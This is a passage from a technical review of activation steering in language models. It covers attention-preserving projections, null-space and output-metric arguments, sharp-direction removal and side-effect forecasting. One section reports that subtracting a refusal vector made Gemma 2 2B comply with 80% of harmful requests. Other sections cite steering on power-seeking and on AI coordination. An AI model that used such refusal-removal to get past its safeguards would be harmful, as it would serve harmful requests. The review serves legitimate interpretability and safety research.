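| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Shortening the vectors in the risk heads recovered only 7 points of utility, while SKOP recovered 33 at almost the same truthfulness. SKOP's advantage therefore comes from the directions it removes, not from weaker steering.

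Testing the two parts of the vector separately, in the risk heads alone, confirms this. The part that SKOP keeps raised truthfulness by 7.4 points and lowered utility by 6, compared with 8.4 and 29 for the full vector. The part that SKOP removes raised truthfulness by only 1.7 points and lowered utility by 18.

One result in the table is hard to explain. SKOP scored 6 points higher on utility than the method that leaves the risk heads unsteered, although both apply the same vectors to the other heads and SKOP also steers the risk heads. Even with less harmful vectors, this extra steering should at best do no further damage. Either the projected vectors partly offset the disturbance from the other heads, or some of the difference is noise, since half of the utility score comes from only 100 GSM8K problems.

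Luo and colleagues varied how much of M's energy the projection removes in Gemma 2 9B. A query in this model has 256 entries, so each head has 256 directions. Utility here is the average of all four tests.

| Energy removed | Directions removed per risk head | Power-seeking | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | – | 1.62 | 57.0 |
| None (ordinary query steering) | 0 | 2.61 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.49 | 43.6 |
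| 70% | 8 | 2.25 | 48.3 |
| 90% | 44 | 2.25 | 50.0 |
| 99% | 180 | 2.09 | 50.6 |

Removing two directions from a fifth of the heads recovered 70% of the lost utility and gave up 12% of the control. Removing more directions sacrificed much more control for each point of utility recovered. Going from 2 directions to 44 recovered another 6 points of utility but lost a quarter of the original gain in power-seeking. Even with 180 directions removed, utility was more than 6 points below the unsteered model, probably because four fifths of the heads still received the original vector.

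At the standard setting of 90%, SKOP kept 64% of the gain in this experiment, compared with 94% in Llama. But in the main comparison on Gemma, ordinary query steering scored 1.93 for power-seeking, below SKOP's 2.25, so it is unclear how much SKOP reduces control in this model.

### What carries the remaining control

Luo and colleagues suggest that SKOP still steers mainly by shifting attention among the focus tokens. Because these tokens receive most of the attention, reweighting them can change a head's output without drawing attention away from the group. They have not tested this and acknowledge that shifts among the tail tokens, or the remaining shifts between focus and tail tokens, could also contribute.

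The heads that SKOP steers without projection are another likely source of its gain. Steering only those heads raised truthfulness by 12 points, two thirds of SKOP's 18-point gain. In the risk heads, any shift of attention among focus tokens must come from the directions that the projection keeps, because a complete projection would prevent these shifts too.

The results for the two projections are also difficult to reconcile. M captures differences among tail keys as well as between tail and focus keys, and tail tokens make up most of a prompt. Removing 90% of M's energy should therefore remove many of the directions in which keys vary overall. Yet SKOP kept most of the steering effect, while the key-invariant projection lost most of it after removing 20% of the key variance.

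SKOP covers fewer heads, but that is only part of the explanation, because the projected vectors also worked well in the risk heads alone. The average difference between focus and tail keys may dominate M, which would make the leading directions of the two matrices differ. Applying the key-invariant projection to the same risk heads would show how much the choice of directions matters.

### Steering that does not depend on attention

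Preserving attention conflicts with keeping control only in query steering. Adding a vector to the activations changes the queries, keys, values and the input to the feed-forward networks, so it can still affect the output through the values and these networks when attention is held fixed.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) measured how much refusal steering relies on attention weights and on values. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with a difference-in-means refusal vector. At every step they also ran the model without steering, recorded all its attention weights and put them into the steered run. Freezing attention removed only 8.83% of the steering effect on average, while freezing the values instead removed 64%.

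Subtracting the refusal vector made Gemma 2 2B comply with 80% of harmful requests. Freezing the attention weights during steering reduced this to 74%, while freezing the value vectors reduced it to 6%.

A model can keep all its unsteered attention weights and remain almost fully steerable for refusal. This is still far from exact preservation, because the values and everything computed from them change. Cheng and colleagues measured only refusal in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether freezing attention would reduce side effects.

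Other kinds of control depend almost entirely on attention. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, a language model that runs the same layers several times. The task was to read a list of people passing a letter to one another and name the person who held it after eight transfers.

The model solved none of the 256 problems without steering and 251 when a trained linear layer adjusted its activations between passes. Restoring the unsteered attention weights in sixteen selected heads reduced the score to zero, while putting the steered weights into an otherwise unsteered run gave 248 correct answers. In smaller models trained to follow paths through a graph, restoring the unsteered attention weights in one layer lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%.

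The difference is probably due to the task. To follow the letter, the model has to use attention to retrieve information from a different sentence, but it can refuse a request by reading the same tokens and responding differently.

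## Directions that barely change the output and directions that change it sharply

Attention is only one of the routes by which steering affects the output. Instead of tracing each route, we can measure how much a change in an activation shifts the model's next-token probabilities. It seems safe to steer along directions that barely shift them, and sensible to remove directions that shift them sharply. A short proof limits how far the first idea can be taken. Removing the sharp directions has improved steering in practice, but the evidence mostly concerns the steered behaviour rather than the behaviour meant to stay the same.

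### The output metric

A context here means the text up to a given token. In each context the model holds an activation h at the chosen layer and gives each possible next token i a probability pᵢ. A small change δ in the activation changes the tokens' scores by about Jδ. As with attention weights, adding the same amount to every score has no effect. To first order, the probability of token i changes by

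pᵢ × ((Jδ)ᵢ − m)

where m is the average score change, with each token weighted by its probability. A token gains probability only if its score rises by more than this average. The full list of probability changes is HJδ, where H is the covariance matrix of the output distribution. It has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere.

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat. For a small δ, the KL divergence between the original and the changed distribution is approximately

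½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

This G is the output metric. The quantity δᵀGδ is the variance of the score changes across tokens, again weighted by probability.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A change that raises all three scores by 0.1 has zero variance and does not change the probabilities. A change that raises only the first score by 0.1 has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0021, so the formula gives a divergence of 0.00105 nats. The true value is 0.00104. If the first score rises by 1 instead, the formula gives 0.105 nats, and the true value is 0.090.

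The formula also works in real models when the steps are small. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared predicted and measured divergences in 99 cases across 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The measured value was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000.

Some directions change the output far more than others. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. The eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. They summarised the spectrum by its effective rank, which equals the number of dimensions if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. The median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which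 have 4,096 dimensions, it was only 3 to 6. For these two models, however, they approximated G with its 50 leading directions, so the measured effective rank could not exceed 50.

Directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero are much rarer. At the last layer, a null direction has to change the scores of tens of thousands of tokens by the same amount. Generally, only one or two directions do this, such as the direction of the activation itself, because the final normalisation step discards them. Wang and colleagues prove that going back through earlier layers adds no null directions, provided each layer's own Jacobian is invertible. They therefore describe the concentration they measured as a large near-null space and do not claim that the exact null space is large.

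### Why a null direction cannot steer

Suppose Gδ = 0 in some context. Then δᵀGδ = 0, so the score changes have zero variance. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the variance can be zero only if every score changes by the same amount, (Jδ)ᵢ = m. Each probability then changes by pᵢ × 0 = 0 to first order.

Any measure of behaviour that depends smoothly on these probabilities, such as the chance that the answer begins with "Great", also has zero first-order change, because that change is a weighted sum of the changes in the probabilities. To first order, a direction that does not change the next-token distribution also does not change any behaviour measured from it, including the one we want to steer.

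A similar argument covers directions that are only nearly null. Let P be the total probability of the tokens that express the target behaviour. The first-order change in P is the covariance between two quantities: the score change, and an indicator that equals 1 for those tokens and 0 for the others. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

|change in P| ≤ √(P(1 − P)) × √(δᵀGδ)

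Raising P from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore requires a divergence of at least 0.1² / (2 × 0.25) = 0.02 nats. If one direction produces a hundredth as much divergence per squared unit of length as another, its largest possible effect on P per unit of length is a tenth as large. Raising the steering strength tenfold can make up for this, but it also raises the divergence a hundredfold, to the same level as the other direction's.

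This minimum divergence comes from the requested change itself. Steering can reach it by raising the scores of all the target tokens equally and leaving the other scores unchanged, which preserves the relative probabilities within each group. Any divergence above the minimum is a side effect, and some methods choose the steering direction to keep it small.

### Larger steps and later tokens

The proof covers an infinitesimal change, but practical steering makes large ones. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that, in general, neither the true divergence nor its quadratic approximation is an upper bound on the other.

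A direction could also appear nearly null when tested with small steps but have a large effect at full steering strength, because later layers may correct small disturbances. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that the activations produced by natural text lie in separate regions, or basins, and that later layers tend to pull a slightly disturbed activation back towards one. On their account, steering works by pushing the activation into a different basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusal and another for compliance. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

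The proof also covers only the next token. Later tokens use keys and values computed from the activation, so a change that doesn't affect the next token can still alter later text. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, ranked directions by how much they varied between prompts, after setting aside the direction of the predicted token. Disturbing the directions that varied most changed the output immediately, while disturbing the next group changed it only several tokens later. The remaining directions had little connection to the next token's score, but the model still needed them to generate text.

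In principle, this could help with steering, because a vector might leave the first token unchanged and redirect the rest of the answer. But it also makes preservation harder to verify. To protect a whole answer, δ has to be null for every later token's distribution as well. The argument above then applies to the whole answer, so to first order, no behaviour that depends on its text can change.

### Protecting some prompts while steering others

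The proof shows that we cannot both steer a model and preserve its behaviour in the same context. It does not rule out a vector that is null in the contexts we want to protect and not null in the ones we want to steer.

Suppose a model's activations have three dimensions, and its output depends only on the first coordinate in a protected context and only on the second in a target context. Adding (0, 1, 0) to the activations in both contexts changes the target output and leaves the protected output unchanged. The protected activation also changes, but only in its second coordinate, which doesn't affect the output in that context.

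To protect many contexts at once, we average their output metrics G. Each δᵀGδ is zero or positive, so the average is zero only if every one of them is zero. The null space of the averaged metric therefore contains exactly the directions that are null in every protected context. Whether any of these directions can be used to steer the model depends on how much the sensitive directions differ between contexts.

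Null-space steering works best when the protected contexts share a limited set of sensitive directions and the target contexts depend on others. If all contexts share the same sensitive directions, a vector that is null for the protected prompts is also null for the targets and cannot steer them. If the sensitive directions differ for every context, the protected prompts soon use up the available dimensions. With about five sensitive directions per context, as in the 8-billion-parameter models above, roughly 800 contexts would cover all 4,096 dimensions. A few long answers could supply that many, because every generated token has its own context.

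Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that all prompts share the same sensitive directions, and so argue that adding prompts would not shrink the null space. Measurements in one model contradict this assumption for its early layers. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) computed Jacobians for 200 contexts in Mamba-2, a language model that uses a recurrent state in place of attention. With each Jacobian flattened into a vector, the average cosine similarity between the Jacobians of two contexts was 0.03 at the first layer, 0.16 at layer 32 and 0.54 at layer 56.

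Null spaces depend on the Jacobian's input directions, and the contexts shared even less there. At the first layer, the best 16 shared input directions accounted for only 7.4% of the Jacobians' total squared size, compared with 66% for the best 16 shared output directions. The output therefore tended to change in similar ways across contexts, but the activation changes that caused this differed from one context to another. The contexts might still share a broader set of a few hundred input directions, and transformers may differ from Mamba-2.

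Picozzi tested whether separate contexts make a practical difference when steering a model to prefer true statements or be less sycophantic. Each experiment used four donor prompts to learn an activation change, four reference prompts to protect and eight new prompts to steer. The method averaged G over the reference prompts and penalised changes to the model's output on them. Across four small models and three sizes of change, the learned vector moved the model's output on the new prompts in the intended direction on average in all 24 settings.

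For the same effect on the donor prompts, the method that used G changed the reference text 3 to 6 times less than one that ignored G. It also changed the text at least 2 times less than a version that computed G from the donor prompts alone, so the choice of contexts matters. However, the protection was partial, and the experiment tested it only on continuations of the same four reference prompts, although it showed that steering carried over to new prompts.

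### The claim that most of activation space is null

In their February 2026 paper on non-identifiability, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94% of activation space lies in the null space of J. This estimate does not show that a model can be steered in thousands of directions without side effects, partly because of how they made it.

For this estimate, they ran 200 prompts, recorded the activations at three layers, and computed the covariance matrix of the activations instead of J. They found 57 to 63 singular values above 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and treated the remaining directions as null.

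This procedure finds directions in which activations rarely vary, whereas the null space of J consists of directions that do not change the output. The two can differ completely. Activations may never vary along some direction in ordinary text, yet pushing them along it could change the output drastically. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the connection between the two.

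The small sample would have produced a large null space in any model. The covariance matrix of 200 activations has at most 199 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 95% of directions in Llama (4,096 dimensions) and 90% in Qwen (2,048 dimensions) would count as null, whatever the model does with them.

The published figures of about 94% for Llama and 86 to 88% for Qwen are below these minimums, so they must have been miscalculated. The paper's formula, which divides the number of null directions by the number of dimensions, gives about 98.5% for Llama and 93 to 94% for Qwen. The published figures match the result of dividing the number of non-null directions by 1,000, instead of by the number of dimensions, and subtracting that from one.

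The tolerance of 0.01 is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations. Elsewhere, the paper defines the effective rank of J with a cut-off of 1% of the largest singular value. A direction just below that cut-off is still far from null, because its effect per unit of length is nearly 1% of the strongest direction's.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that random directions are not null. Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector, orthogonal to the steering vector and of the same length, and measured how far the full set of output scores moved. The random vector moved the scores 54 to 84% as far as the steering vector had in Llama, and 85 to 105% as far in Qwen. A vector in the null space would have barely moved them. Part of the random vector's effect could be a common shift of all the scores, which does not change the probabilities, but the paper does not separate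 this shift from the rest.

They draw a different conclusion because the orthogonal vector moved the scores 27 to 53% less than a random vector did, but the two tests were not comparable. They added the orthogonal vector to the steering vector, whereas they replaced the steering vector with the random one, which removes one effect and adds another. If those two effects have similar sizes and unrelated directions, then by Pythagoras' theorem the replacement should move the scores about √2 times as far as the addition. The addition's change divided by the replacement's should then be about 0.71, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73. We would expect this result if the orthogonal vectors were no less disruptive than any others.

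None of this affects their theorem, which needs only one null direction to produce infinitely many equivalent steering vectors. But even if the measurement of a 94% null space were correct, it would not mean that 94% of directions are available for control, because adding a direction to a steering vector has no first-order effect in contexts where that direction is null. The useful directions are null for protected contexts and sensitive for target contexts, and we cannot infer how many of these exist from an estimate of the null space's overall size.

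### The steering Hessian

One can take an ordinary steering vector and remove the directions in which the output responds most, rather than look for directions in which it barely responds. In October 2026, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues tested this approach in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*.

They begin with a loss, L(v), that measures how well a vector v produces the target behaviour. For each task, they choose a token that signals the behaviour when it comes first in the answer. "Great", for example, signals positive sentiment. In the sycophancy task, the aim is for the model to correct a misconception instead of agreeing with it, and "Actually" signals a correction. The loss for one prompt is −log of the probability that the steered model starts its answer with the chosen token, and L(v) is the average over prompts.

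The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. It measures curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as v moves in each direction. Differentiating the loss twice gives

steering Hessian = α² × average over prompts of (JᵀHJ + curvature of the later layers)

The first term is the output metric from above, averaged over the prompts and evaluated at the steered activations. Only the second term depends on the target token, because it weights the curvature of each token's score by the slope of the loss.

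The full Hessian would have millions of entries, so Azizi and colleagues estimate only its main eigenvectors. They move v slightly forwards and backwards along a direction and compare the gradients of the loss, which gives the product of the Hessian with that direction. An iterative method combines 40 such products into approximate eigenvectors. The calculation uses 12 prompts and takes about 40 seconds per layer. The 15 eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues are the "sharp" directions.

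Sharp removal projects these 15 directions out of the steering vector. If they hold a fraction ε of its squared length, both the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors and the ratio of their lengths are equal to

√(1 − ε)

In the experiments, ε was between 1 and 5%. At 5%, √(1 − ε) is 0.975, so the vector keeps almost the same direction and becomes only 2.5% shorter. Across all conditions, the cosine with the original vector stayed above 0.974 and the length fell by less than 3%. Fifteen random directions would hold about 0.4% of the squared length, so the steering vectors lean only slightly towards the sharp directions.

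### Steering along the sharp directions

Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four tasks, at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. They first kept only the part of each steering vector that lay in the sharp directions and scaled it up to the original length. They counted the intended behaviour as reversed when the steered model gave the target token a lower probability than an opposing one. Steering along the sharp directions reversed the behaviour on most inputs in all 36 conditions. The table shows the percentage of reversals for two of the tasks at an early, a middle and a late layer.

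| Model | Sentiment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 / 74 / 77 | 53 / 84 / 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 / 79 / 76 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 / 69 / 60 | 88 / 76 / 86 |

These percentages also count inputs on which the unsteered model already preferred the opposing token, because the measure does not compare the model's output before and after steering. Random directions gave rates of 60 to 86% in most conditions. Seventeen of the 36 rates for the sharp directions are above that range, and a random direction could have produced rates as high as the other 19.

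The tests on full answers are more convincing. Steering along the sharp directions reversed the behaviour in 9 of 9 sentiment conditions and 9 of 10 sycophancy conditions. When tested with 200 answers per condition instead of 50, the same steering made the model less honest in all 10 sycophancy conditions.

Azizi and colleagues explain the reversals by noting that J varies from prompt to prompt, so a push along a sharp direction has large and erratic effects. This would explain a mixture of successes and failures, but not why the sharp directions failed on 99 to 100% of inputs in Llama's sycophancy task. Either pushing along these directions consistently works against the behaviour in that task, or the model already gave the opposing token a higher probability before steering.

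Azizi and colleagues also tested the flattest directions their method had found, which steered well. For sentiment in Qwen at layer 21, the target token was more probable than the opposing one in all 1,000 tests. The paper places these directions in the approximate null space of J, but they are only the flattest of the 40 that the method found in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so the result need not contradict the proof that null directions cannot steer. When the researchers ran more iterations in one condition, the method found directions with still smaller eigenvalues. They also scaled the flat part of the vector up to full length, which compensates for a weak response in the same way as a higher steering strength.

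### What sharp removal improved

Removing the sharp directions from the steering vector improved generated text in all 25 conditions tested, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. At one layer of Mistral, it raised the sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In the sycophancy task, "improved" means only that the cleaned vectors damaged honesty less than the original ones. The original vectors were supposed to make the model correct misconceptions but often had the opposite effect. In the larger test, the cleaned vectors' advantage ranged from 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the refusal task, the original vectors sometimes weakened refusal, and removing the sharp directions generally corrected this.

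Reversing the sign of a vector that works backwards did not solve the problem. On sycophancy, the cleaned vector did better than the reversed one in 8 of 10 conditions. Removing the directions in which activations vary most did not help either. For sentiment in Qwen at layer 21, Azizi and colleagues projected out the top 15 such directions, measured on Wikipedia text, and the vector then slightly favoured the opposing token. These 15 directions overlapped with the sharp ones no more than two random sets of directions would. This is another reason not to estimate the null space of J from the covariance of activations. It also means that a method like AlphaSteer, which protects the directions where harmless activations are large, may leave the sharpest ones unprotected.

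For sycophancy in Llama, removing five directions from the steering vector worked best, and removing 25 gave worse results. The proof suggests why there must be a limit, since a vector stripped of every direction that affects the output could not steer.

Azizi and colleagues also report that sharp removal reduces curvature by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4. This factor is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sixteenth, so it compares the highest possible curvature before and after removal. The steering vectors were never close to the original maximum. If 5% of a vector's squared length lies in the sharp directions and the largest eigenvalue is four times the sixteenth, the vector's curvature is at most 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times the sixteenth eigenvalue. After removal, the limit is the sixteenth eigenvalue itself. The published factor does not measure the actual reduction, which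 may be larger or smaller than fourfold.

The effect on the output distribution is better evidence. Azizi and colleagues compared the next-token distributions with and without steering as the model wrote its answer. In Llama, at a steering strength of 3, the original vector produced a KL divergence of about 19 nats, and removing its sharp component reduced this by a factor of 3 to 4. A component with 2.6% of the vector's squared length therefore caused most of the disturbance.

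But the remaining 5 or 6 nats are still a very large change. A divergence of 5 nats can mean that one distribution gives a token a probability of 100% and the other gives it less than 1%. Some of this change is intended, but the measurement does not show how much.

### Why low curvature does not protect other behaviour

The steering Hessian measures how the loss for the target behaviour responds, on prompts chosen for that behaviour. In the sentiment task, these are 12 neutral prompts, and the loss depends on the probability of a token such as "Great" at the start of the answer. A direction that disrupts arithmetic could be almost flat by this measure, because none of the neutral prompts require arithmetic.

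Suppose a steering vector is (0.2, 1, 0.2). The sentiment loss has high curvature along the first axis and almost none along the third, while the model's performance in mathematics has high curvature along the third and almost none along the first. Removing the component along the sentiment loss's sharp direction gives (0, 1, 0.2). This makes sentiment steering more stable but leaves the component that disturbs mathematics unchanged.

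Azizi and colleagues expect the sharp directions to depend little on the choice of target token if the averaged output metric dominates the Hessian. They tested this for sycophancy in Llama by replacing the single token with sets of six to eight tokens for each kind of answer. The old and new sharp directions had an average cosine of 0.61, which is well above chance but far from full agreement. The cleaned vectors performed about equally well, with honesty scores of 0.85 and 0.83.

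This test varied only the wording of prompts for one behaviour, sycophancy. Prompts for an unrelated behaviour would have different activations and Jacobians. If sensitive directions vary between contexts as much in these models as they do in Mamba-2's early layers, the sensitive directions for one set of prompts will not include many of the ones that matter for another. The calculation also covers only the first token of the answer, and some side effects appear later.

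Sharp removal leaves at least 95% of the vector's squared length in place, even on the prompts that the Hessian covers. The method has no protected set, and its formula does not require any output to stay the same.

Azizi and colleagues checked one side effect of refusal steering, whether models also refuse safe questions, using 100 such questions from XSTest. Qwen wrongly refused 4% of them without steering, 16% with the original vector and 11% with the cleaned one. Llama's rate was 11 to 12% in all three cases. When they doubled the steering strength in Qwen, it refused 53% of the questions outright with the original vector. With the cleaned vector, it refused only 6% outright, but most of its answers were only partly helpful.

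## Removing the directions of other behaviours

Unlike sharp removal, a more direct constraint targets a specific behaviour that someone wants to keep, such as honesty. That behaviour's vector is computed by the usual difference in means, and the component along it is subtracted from the steering vector. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, the earlier method for reducing false refusals, removes the direction of true refusal in this way.

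Many side effects of steering are worth preventing. In the benchmark *SteeringSafety*, harmful changes accounted for 84.3% of the measured entanglement (the change in behaviours other than the steered one). They made up 60% of the non-zero changes by number, so they must have been larger on average than the beneficial ones.

### The subtraction and its cost

Let v be the steering vector and w the vector for the protected behaviour. The subtraction gives

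v′ = v − (v·w / ‖w‖²) w

which is orthogonal to w. If v and w have length one and cosine similarity c, the length of the new vector is

‖v′‖ = √(1 − c²)

Removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with the steering vector shortens the vector by 5%, and a cosine of 0.9 shortens it by 56%. Vectors for related behaviours can have cosines close to 0.9. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.87 in Llama 2 7B Chat between the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems. Protecting either behaviour while steering the other would shorten the steering vector by about half. For power and wealth, the cosine is 0.73 and the vector would be 32% shorter.

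A user can scale v′ back to the length of v, but it still points in a different direction. At c = 0.9, the cosine between the two is only 0.44. A correction that reweights the shared direction would change the vector less, but would leave some of the overlap.

Protecting several behaviours requires removing the steering vector's projection onto the subspace that their vectors span. Subtracting the component along each vector in turn does not achieve this unless the vectors are orthogonal to each other, because a later subtraction can restore part of what an earlier one removed.

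A simple calculation shows when the subtraction would work. Suppose that behaviour responds linearly to small pushes. Then

side effect of v′ = side effect of v − c × (effect of w on its own behaviour)

Subtracting cw from v removes the side effect only if v changed the protected behaviour by exactly c times as much as w does. For example, c might be 0.3 and w might raise the protected behaviour by 1 point. If v raised it by 0.3 points, the subtraction removes the whole side effect. If v raised it by 0.8 points, 0.5 remain. If v lowered it by 0.2 points despite the positive cosine, v′ lowers it by 0.5, which is a worse side effect than before.

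### Couplings that survive the subtraction

In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues tested the subtraction on side effects they had deliberately created. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 invented documents about a fictitious character with two traits, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The three characters they used were Ducky, who explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends; Quanquer, who is fascinated by quantum research and wants to conquer humanity; and Acaciawl, who loves owls and acacia trees.

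After this training, the model showed almost no sign of either habit. But when Hahm and colleagues trained it further to show just one of them, the other also appeared in 49 to 93% of answers. They call such a link a behavioural coupling.

Steering could also bring out the coupled habit. The researchers computed a vector for each habit from the model's answers to prompts that called for the habit and to prompts that called for a contrasting answer or a refusal. They searched the model's 32 layers one at a time, adding one habit's vector at various strengths, then repeated the search after subtracting that vector's component along the other habit's vector. The table gives the highest rate of the unwanted habit in each search.

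| Steered habit | Unwanted habit | Original vector | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum research | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

The steered habit reached 100% in every case, with and without the subtraction. The unwanted habits never appeared without steering, or when the researchers steered a copy of Qwen3.5-9B that had not been trained on the documents. Overlap between the two vectors therefore cannot fully explain the side effect.

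We cannot tell from this experiment how much the subtraction weakened the side effect at a given strength. Each rate comes from ten answers, so each difference in the table is a single answer. The search also covered all layers and strengths again after the subtraction, and the most effective ones changed. A stronger push may therefore have made up for a weaker vector. The unwanted habits appeared only within limited ranges of layers and strengths. The highest rates for the two habits may come from different settings, so some settings might produce the steered habit alone.

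A separate test makes it less likely that the side effect comes from how the researchers computed the vectors. They used no steering vector, only a system prompt that asked for the harmless habit and nothing else. The unwanted habit still appeared in 56% of answers for Acaciawl, 47% for Quanquer and 45% for Ducky, so the model itself must have linked the two habits. Later layers could produce the second habit in response to the first, even if the steering vector had no component along the second habit's direction at the layer where the vector was added. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

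They did break the link by changing the weights. They trained the model to give lower probability to 1,000 example answers that showed the unwanted habit, then trained it on the intended habit as before. The unwanted habit appeared in none of the answers, while the intended one appeared in 98 to 100%. This test brought out the habits through further training rather than steering, so it does not show that the remedy would work for steering.

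Both remedies require someone to know which behaviour to protect, and couplings can make that hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers added documents that linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. No document linked whisky to rubber ducks. After further training on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers.

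### Measuring and forecasting side effects

In August 2026, Ong and colleagues found that side effects are also common in models that nobody has trained to have them. They arranged their measurements in a matrix in which each row is a steered behaviour, each column is one of 67 measured behaviours, and each entry is the rate at which the measured score changes with steering strength. To fill the matrix, they generated about 128,000 answers per model, using 96 prompts and five steering strengths.

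The largest side effects exceeded one point on the four-point scale. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised the model's initiative, its tendency to make unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points.

One broad pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Steering tends to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and behaviours such as giving examples rise or fall with this. When Ong and colleagues removed the pattern from the matrix, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged, so removing a single direction for elaboration may not prevent most side effects.

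In the matrix, 18 to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other do so with opposite signs, so that steering towards one increases the other, while steering towards the other reduces the first. Thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty are one such pair. The cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, and by the linear formula above, the subtraction worsens any side effect whose sign is opposite to the cosine's. For these pairs, the subtraction must therefore worsen one of the two side effects unless the cosine is zero.

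Vector similarity is a poor guide to the size of side effects too. Cosine similarity explained 19% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B, 6% in Gemma 3 4B and 1% in Gemma 3 12B. In all three models, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal vector had a slightly negative correlation with the measured effect on refusal, although a common safety check assumes that a low cosine means steering won't affect refusal. Ong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, which found that making steering vectors orthogonal did not eliminate interference.

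Ong and colleagues had more success with a forecast that treats the steered and affected behaviours differently. For each behaviour j that might change, they fit a probe rⱼ, a vector whose dot product with an activation at a later layer estimates how strongly the text shows that behaviour. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. Both use only one or two thousand ordinary answers, with no steering. The forecast for steering with vᵢ is

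predicted side effect on j = rⱼ·(Wvᵢ)

The table gives the average rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects for behaviours whose rows of the matrix were withheld from the method. A value of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The last row gives an estimate of the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow.

| Forecast | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
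| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity, adjusted for shared variation | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe and matrix W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

For the 10% of side effects that the probe method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity got the sign right in 66 to 75% of cases on its own largest predictions, and in a matched comparison the difference between the two methods was within the noise. The probe method's top 10% also included only about a fifth of the side effects that were actually largest.

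Since rⱼ·(Wvᵢ) equals (Wᵀrⱼ)·vᵢ, the forecast suggests removing Wᵀrⱼ, the direction to which the affected behaviour is sensitive, from the steering vector, rather than removing the vector that induces that behaviour. Ong and colleagues did not test this. Their forecast misses much of the variation, so the change would probably reduce side effects rather than eliminate them.

### An exact separation of coordinates

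Ogasawara and colleagues (October 2026) make a stronger case for the geometric approach. They study a slightly different problem, how to steer several behaviours at once without each disturbing the others, and prove that exact separation is possible if we measure it in the activations.

Take k linearly independent steering vectors u₁, …, u_k. Any activation can be written in exactly one way as

h = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z_ku_k + r

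where the remainder r is orthogonal to all k vectors. The numbers z₁, …, z_k are the activation's coordinates. To compute them, let U be the matrix with the steering vectors as columns and Q a matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis for the same subspace. With V = QᵀU, the coordinates are

z = V⁻¹Qᵀh

One then changes the chosen coordinates and adds the pieces back together. By the theorem, every combination of coordinate values is reachable, changing one coordinate leaves the others and r unchanged, and the order of the changes does not matter.

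Raising z₁ by 1 adds the original vector u₁, including its overlap with u₂, so this is not the same as subtracting a component, despite the name "orthogonal". Suppose u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is u₁ + u₂ = (1.6, 0.8). Raising z₁ by 1 changes the activation to (2.6, 0.8), which also increases its dot product with u₂ by 0.6.

| Change | Coordinates (z₁, z₂) | Dot product with u₂ |
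|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1.6 |
| Add u₁ | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| Add u₁ minus its component along u₂ | (2, 0.4) | 1.6 |

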